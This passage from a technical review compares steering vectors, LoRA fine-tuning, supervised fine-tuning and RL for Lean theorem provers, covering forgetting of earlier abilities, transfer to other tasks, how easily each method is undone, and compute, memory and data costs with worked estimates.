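The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Suppose the original model gives a wrong answer with probability 60%, correct solution B with 30% and correct solution C with 10%. Keeping only the correct solutions and rescaling gives B 75% and C 25%, with a divergence of log 2.5 ≈ 0.92 from the original. A model that perfectly imitates a teacher who always writes C is also always correct, but its divergence is much larger, at log 10 ≈ 2.30.

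Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution closest to the starting model in this sense. SFT moves the model towards whatever solutions the trainer supplies, which may be close or distant.

They tested this explanation with a small image classifier that had to label digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally right. This time they measured KL divergence in the other direction, from the original model to the trained one, and it predicted almost all the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). When they used SFT on the set of correct labels closest to the original model, the model forgot even less than with RL. SFT therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL if its examples are close to what the model would have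 produced.

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own attempts and also learns from failures, and a further experiment tested these two differences separately. A version that used only the model's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while a method that learned from failures written by another model behaved like SFT. The reduced forgetting therefore came from training on the model's own attempts. This suggests that expert iteration on a prover's own proofs may cause less forgetting than imitating another prover's, though Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test provers.

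The relationship was weaker in the language models (R² = 0.71), and the researchers don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old abilities. In the image experiment, neither the size of the weight changes (R² between 0.34 and 0.58) nor the size of the changes to hidden states (0.52 to 0.55) predicted forgetting well. A LoRA correction or a steering vector isn't automatically safe because it changes few numbers.

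### RL can forget too

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) supports the general pattern but qualifies it. It trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on science questions with SFT and with RL, then measured the damage to groups of attention heads that earlier abilities depend on. The model learned the new task faster with SFT than with RL, but SFT damaged more of these groups. KL divergence alone didn't fully predict the forgetting.

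*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives stronger counter-evidence. It trained models on a sequence of varied reasoning tasks with images and text, and found severe forgetting with RL as well as SFT. It notes that some of the more favourable studies used a narrow range of tasks. Staying close to the previous model at each stage may not be enough to prevent forgetting if the stages add up to a large change.

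*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites evidence that SFT causes less forgetting when the training text is close to what the model would write itself, and that self-distillation can also help. But with self-distillation, the student can pick up the teacher's bad habits, as Chen, Liu and colleagues found.

A simpler method is replay, which mixes old training data with the new. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes combining original training data for Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, with new answers generated by that model. This lets the developers choose which abilities to protect, including step-by-step reasoning, but they can choose only abilities they think of in advance.

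### Does training on formal proofs help elsewhere?

There is very little direct evidence on whether proof data improves ordinary mathematics, programming or general reasoning. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran one relevant test in *From Informal to Formal*. They built about 14,000 training examples from verified proofs and specifications in five formal languages, including Lean and Rocq. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each of two general instruction datasets, with and without these examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent, first without the formal data and then with it.

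| Benchmark | UltraChat | Tulu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 17.5 → 16.2 | 27.4 → 29.5 |
| GSM8K | 61.3 → 62.3 | 75.8 → 75.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 62.6 → 62.1 | 62.5 → 63.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 19.5 → 31.7 | 64.0 → 64.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 36.4 → 35.2 | 48.8 → 49.4 |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than Cao and colleagues' claim that formal data may improve all three kinds of ability. Half of the ten scores changed by less than 1 point, and of the two MATH scores, one rose and the other fell. The only large gain was on HumanEval with UltraChat, where the model solved 20 more of the 164 problems. The same model did slightly worse on MBPP, another programming test, so the gain may have more to do with HumanEval's format than with programming ability.

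This experiment also provides little evidence about Lean in particular. Most of the examples were short pieces of Rocq, and only about 1,300 of the proof pieces were in Lean, whereas some modern provers are trained on hundreds of thousands of Lean examples. A better test would compare one of those provers with the model it started from on ordinary word problems and programming tasks.

On transfer in the other direction, *MA-LoT* (2025) reports that training an existing Lean prover on step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language barely improved its proofs, while adding Lean examples helped much more. For steering, Kirtania and Iyer obtained only one Rocq proof with a Lean vector, which is too little evidence to show transfer.

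### A prover that stopped using tools

Heavy proof training can cause large losses on other benchmarks. In *Awakening the Sleeping Agent*, Chung, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether Goedel-Prover-V2 could still call tools, such as a weather service or a database, when asked to. The model's developers had made it by fine-tuning the general model Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million formal-mathematics examples and then applying RL.

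They then fine-tuned the prover on 100 examples of searching Mathlib before writing a proof. The table gives accuracy on requests that need a tool and on requests where no available tool fits, as well as the number of theorems proved in 32 attempts. ProofNet is a benchmark of 186 undergraduate theorems.

| Model | Tool needed | No tool fits | ProofNet (of 186) | miniF2F (of 244) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
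| Qwen3-32B | 89.4% | 80.0% | 25 | 35 |
| Prover after SFT | 4.6% | 95.8% | 40 | 205 |
| + 100 examples | 83.8% | 21.7% | 48 | 200 |
| Prover after SFT and RL | 18.1% | 91.3% | 42 | 214 |
| + 100 examples | 85.8% | 21.7% | 50 | 203 |

Proof training made the model much better at proofs but almost eliminated its tool calls. Its high scores on cases where no tool fits are misleading, because a model that hardly ever calls a tool will usually get those cases right.

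A hundred examples can't have taught the model to use tools from scratch, especially since they covered only Mathlib searches and used a different format from the test. Chung and colleagues conclude that proof training had suppressed the ability without erasing it. The same may be true of some of the losses that Huan and colleagues found after SFT, such as the near-zero scores on HaluEval.

The recovery was incomplete. The retrained models called a tool in most cases where none was suitable, probably because every training example included a tool call. They also proved 5 and 11 fewer theorems on miniF2F. Their gains on ProofNet came partly from looking up theorems, since most of their successful proofs used at least one theorem they had found.

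### Undoing each method

A steering vector does not change the model's weights, so a program can apply it to a request for a proof but not to a request for a translation. If the program stops steering partway through an answer, the vector can still affect the rest of the answer through the text already written and the stored states of earlier tokens.

A program can switch off a separate LoRA adapter in the same way, by leaving out the correction BA that the adapter adds to each weight matrix W. If a developer has merged the adapter by replacing W with W + BA, they have to subtract BA or load the original weights. After full fine-tuning, they need a saved copy of the original model. Steering is therefore easier to undo than a merged adapter or full fine-tuning, but not easier than a separate adapter.

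Switching matters because even a small adapter can have large side effects. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) trained separate LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on different datasets. A mathematics adapter raised GSM8K accuracy from 9.8% to 45.0% but lowered accuracy at judging the sentiment of Flipkart product reviews from 63.6% to 46.1%. A programming adapter raised GSM8K accuracy to 19.2%, while the mathematics adapter slightly lowered programming accuracy. The topic of the training data was a poor guide to these effects, some of which Krishna and colleagues trace to other properties of the data, such as answer length.

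A program that knows a request is about product reviews can leave the mathematics adapter off. Switching the adapter on and off is less useful when one task needs both the new ability and the one that training damaged, as when a prover has to search Mathlib during a proof. Chung and colleagues tried to keep both by blending the weights of the SFT prover with those of Qwen3-32B in steps of 10%. As the share of the original model grew, the blended model resumed calling tools but proved fewer theorems, and no blend kept both abilities strong.

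## What each method costs

Steering and fine-tuning both require resources to make the data, compute the vector or train the weights, choose settings, run the result and keep it up to date. The Lean steering study claims a 60-fold saving over LoRA, but this covers only computing the vector versus training the weights.

### The 60-fold saving

Kirtania and Iyer report that computing their steering vector took about one hour on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and that LoRA needed 60 times as long. They don't give LoRA's running time, but the ratio implies about 60 hours.

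The gap looks much smaller when measured in computation. For each pair of prompts, extraction runs the model once over each text, for a total of two forward passes. LoRA training used only the prompt with the thought but went over it three times, and each training pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. LoRA therefore needs the equivalent of about six forward passes per pair, or three times as much computation as extraction if the two prompts are about equally long. This ratio is the same for any model size and any number of pairs.

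This leaves another factor of 20 unexplained. It could come from less efficient software, from several training runs, or from the proof searches that Kirtania and Iyer ran after each epoch to score the LoRA models. These searches are part of testing, which steering also requires.

The one-hour figure also appears to leave out three things:

- **Filtering the pairs.** The model wrote a response to each prompt in 10,000 pairs. Kirtania and Iyer kept the roughly 7,400 pairs where both responses were valid proof steps and differed from each other.
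- **Choosing the strength.** They settled on α = 0.8 after validation experiments. Trying one strength on miniF2F's 244 validation theorems, with 32 attempts of 1,000 tokens each, would mean generating 7.8 million tokens. Extraction from all 20,000 prompts would take about 10 million tokens if they average 500 each.
- **Writing the thoughts.** The thoughts came from the Lean-STaR data. LoRA used them too, so this cost doesn't favour either method, but a researcher without such a dataset would have to make one.

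### A worked example

For a model with 7 billion weights, a forward pass takes about 14 billion operations per token, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Full fine-tuning adds a backward pass, which carries the error back through the layers and computes a gradient for every weight. Each of these two steps takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so full fine-tuning takes about 42 billion operations per token. LoRA takes about 28 billion because it skips nearly all of the weight gradients. These counts leave out the work of comparing tokens in attention, which matters mainly for long texts.

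The example makes these assumptions:

- Extraction covers 20,000 texts of 500 tokens.
- The steering sweep tries 30 settings on 60 problems, with four answers of 2,000 tokens per problem.
- LoRA trains on 7,400 examples of 500 tokens for three epochs.
- Tuning LoRA means trying four learning rates and three ranks, and saving the model after each epoch. This takes 12 training runs and gives 36 versions, which the researcher scores in the same way as the steering settings.
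- RL makes 100 updates to all the weights. Each uses 128 problems with 16 attempts of 2,000 tokens, and the model generates each token once and trains on it once.

| Step | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the vector | 10 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Steering sweep | 14.4 million | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| One LoRA run | 11.1 million | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| LoRA with full tuning | 150 million | 4.0 × 10¹⁸ |
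| One RL run | 410 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

Steering takes 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations for extraction and the sweep together, slightly more than one LoRA run. With full tuning, LoRA takes about 12 times as many operations as steering, but trying only three learning rates would take less than three times as many. RL takes 67 times as many operations as steering, even before any tuning.

If Pythagoras-Prover's roughly 800,000 SFT examples averaged 4,000 tokens, one pass over them with LoRA would take 9.0 × 10¹⁹ operations for a 7-billion-parameter model, about four times as many as the RL run. Generating and checking the proofs would take more compute.

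The steering sweep takes more compute than extraction, and the difference could be much larger. Braun and colleagues' results on other behaviours suggest that 500 pairs are enough for a stable reasoning vector. If so, extraction would take a twentieth as much compute as it does now, and the sweep's compute would not change.

### Why operations don't translate directly into hours

An A100 can perform at most about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, which is realistic when the model processes whole texts, extraction would take 19 minutes and one LoRA run 41 minutes. So the hour that Kirtania and Iyer report for extraction is plausible, but 60 hours for one small LoRA run is implausible.

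Generating text uses the GPU much less efficiently. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all 14 GB of weights from memory. That takes about 7 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only about 0.1. If the model wrote one answer at a time, the steering sweep would take 28 hours. If it wrote 64 answers at once, each read of the weights would produce 64 tokens, and the sweep could take as little as 26 minutes. Research code for steering often lacks this kind of optimisation, so a sweep can take far longer than you would estimate from its operation count.

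RL has the same problem on a larger scale. The GPUs may also have to wait for the longest attempt in a batch to finish, or for Lean to check the proofs.

Researchers can shorten the wait by using more GPUs. Cai and colleagues, who trained vectors to imitate RL-trained models, used 8 or 32 H20 GPUs for models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Steering can also need substantial training if a small network replaces the vector, as in FlowSteer.

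### What trained vectors save

Training a vector instead of the weights saves a lot of memory. In a common setup with the Adam optimiser, full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages. For 7 billion weights, that is about 112 GB, more than an 80 GB A100 can hold.

LoRA already achieves nearly all of this saving. It needs 14 GB for the frozen weights and about 0.13 GB for 8.4 million trainable parameters. Training one vector at each of 32 layers instead reduces the 0.13 GB to about 0.002 GB, which hardly changes the total.

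All three methods also need memory for hidden states. *MetroRLHF* (2025) explains that a model generating text can discard earlier hidden states, while training has to work back through the whole sequence at once. Training fewer parameters therefore doesn't remove the need for this memory.

Training only vectors doesn't save much computation either, because the error still has to travel back through the layers and the model still has to generate every attempt. In the RL example, it would cut the total by about a quarter, from 2.3 × 10¹⁹ to 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations.

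In RL, the training program also has to send each update to the GPUs that generate the attempts. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Sinii and colleagues found that sending the vectors took 0.07 seconds per update, compared with 5.32 seconds for the full weights. Over the whole run, this came to 22 seconds instead of 28 minutes.

They also list the optimiser's memory as 128 KB for vectors and 7.5 GB for full fine-tuning. Both figures correspond to one byte per trainable number. Adam stores two running averages for each trainable number, so at 4 bytes per average the figures would be about 1 MB and 64 GB. The ratio is about 60,000 to 1 in both cases.

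Better software can reduce the advantage in sending updates. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for running language models, reports moving the weights of the roughly trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 in 7.53 seconds. Few researchers could reproduce this, because it took 48 machines with eight H100 GPUs each.

### Learning from few examples

Steering may also need less data than fine-tuning. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) compared steering with LoRA at several dataset sizes, using TruthfulQA and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. TruthfulQA doesn't test reasoning, but they also measured side effects on benchmarks that do.

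SKOP steers the model's queries instead of the residual stream. In an attention head, each token has a query and a key, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match its query. Adding a vector to the queries can draw attention away from the few tokens that matter, such as the numbers in a word problem. SKOP finds the 20% of heads most prone to this and removes the part of the vector that causes it.

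The table gives scores from their main comparison. The ARC and GSM8K scores are averages over four steering tasks, including TruthfulQA and power-seeking.

| Method | TruthfulQA | ARC Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 46.1 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 38.5 | 29.0 |
| Difference of means, residual stream | 76.8 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Difference of means, queries | 66.1 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
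| SKOP | 65.9 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

At every dataset size, both SKOP and ordinary query steering did substantially better than LoRA on TruthfulQA. More examples also made LoRA's side effects worse, while SKOP's scores on the other benchmarks stayed stable.

The comparison favours steering in some ways, because Luo and colleagues chose the steering strength with a sweep on each task but used a single standard LoRA configuration, which adapted only the query and key matrices. LoRA's 46-point drop on GSM8K suggests that it was badly tuned or had learned an answer style that doesn't suit word problems. Luo and colleagues say that their comparison with fine-tuning is not exhaustive.

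SKOP also needs a second dataset to identify which tokens matter. By default, this dataset has 4,000 examples from four sources, including GSM8K. As few as 250 examples were enough for a large improvement over ordinary query steering. The dataset sizes in the comparison don't include this second dataset.

Without this correction, steering took little compute but damaged the model. In a separate test with a power-seeking vector, ordinary query steering lowered accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems from 75% to 53%. Eleven of the answers included the false claim that necessary information was missing. For example, one question gave the cost of a pizza delivery as $15, but the model answered that it couldn't work out the total without knowing that cost. With SKOP, accuracy was 70%, and only one answer contained this kind of error.

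Fine-tuning can also work with little data when the model already has the ability. Chung and colleagues needed only 100 examples to get a Lean prover to call tools again.

### Running a steered model

Adding a vector at one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 4,000 additions per token, which is negligible next to the 14 billion operations the model already performs for each token. A LoRA adapter with 8.4 million parameters adds about 0.12% to that computation if it is kept separate from the model's weights, and nothing if it is merged into them.

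Prompting also adds very little computation. In *On representation steering*, Zhengxuan Wu (2025) estimates that a 100-token instruction adds about 0.06% to the computation for each new token once the context reaches 4,096 tokens. Wu argues that researchers should stop calling steering "very cheap" without comparing it with a prompt, especially since vectors and adapters also require extra files and integration work.

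Steering requires access to the model's hidden states, which a service that returns only text doesn't provide. Hsiang and colleagues consider the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 too large to fine-tune in practice, so their Lean software sends requests to a hosted copy, which users can't steer either. Running the model locally would take at least 671 GB of memory at one byte per weight, or nine 80 GB GPUs.

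Standard software also supports weight changes better than edits to hidden states. An earlier vLLM post (2026) describes built-in functions for loading new weights into a running model during RL. For their vector runs, Cai and colleagues had to switch off CUDA graphs, which speed up generation by replaying a recorded sequence of GPU operations. They kept CUDA graphs on for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Storing the vector as a bias, where possible, avoids this problem.

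Some steering methods take much more computation to run. Wang and colleagues' method runs a search for each input, and Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids run two models at once.

### Answer length and number of attempts

For most methods, the length of the answers affects total compute far more than the edit does. Steering can make answers several times longer, as it did when models had been told to answer directly. It can also shorten them, as SEAL did.

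In the worked example, a 2,000-token answer takes 2.8 × 10¹³ operations, so extracting the vector and choosing its settings take as much computation as generating about 12,000 answers. If steering shortened every answer by 20%, it would save that much computation after about 61,000 answers.

The RL run takes about as much compute as generating 820,000 answers. That is a lot for a small experiment, but a single evaluation of a prover can take more. With 8,192 attempts at each of miniF2F's 244 test theorems, the model would write about 2 million answers. If RL let the prover reach the same score with half as many attempts, it would save about 1 million answers per evaluation, which is more compute than the RL run took.

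### When the model or Lean changes

A steering vector may stop working when the model is updated, because the new version may represent the same property in a different direction. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar tested this with directions for cognitive biases such as base-rate neglect. A direction that controlled an instruction-tuned model did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained on reasoning traces. One pair they compared, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, shares the same architecture.

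A steering vector made for one model sometimes works on another, as when Zhuang and colleagues reused their filtered vector on two related models. But a developer has to test whether it works on each new model, and the best steering strength may be different even if the direction still works. LoRA has a similar problem, because training fits each correction to a particular set of weights.

Starting again takes less work with steering than with RL. The developer can reuse the contrasting prompts and the development problems. Repeating extraction and the sweep would take another 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations in the example. If the vectors are built from a model's own traces, the developer also needs new traces.

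Lean changes too, and Hsiang and colleagues note that new versions often aren't backward compatible. A prover that has learned the old names of lemmas and tactics may need further training on updated proofs. Hsiang and colleagues' software also does a new training run for each collection of Lean code that a user adds. A vector that encourages reasoning in words may still work with a new version of Lean, but it can't teach the model the new names.
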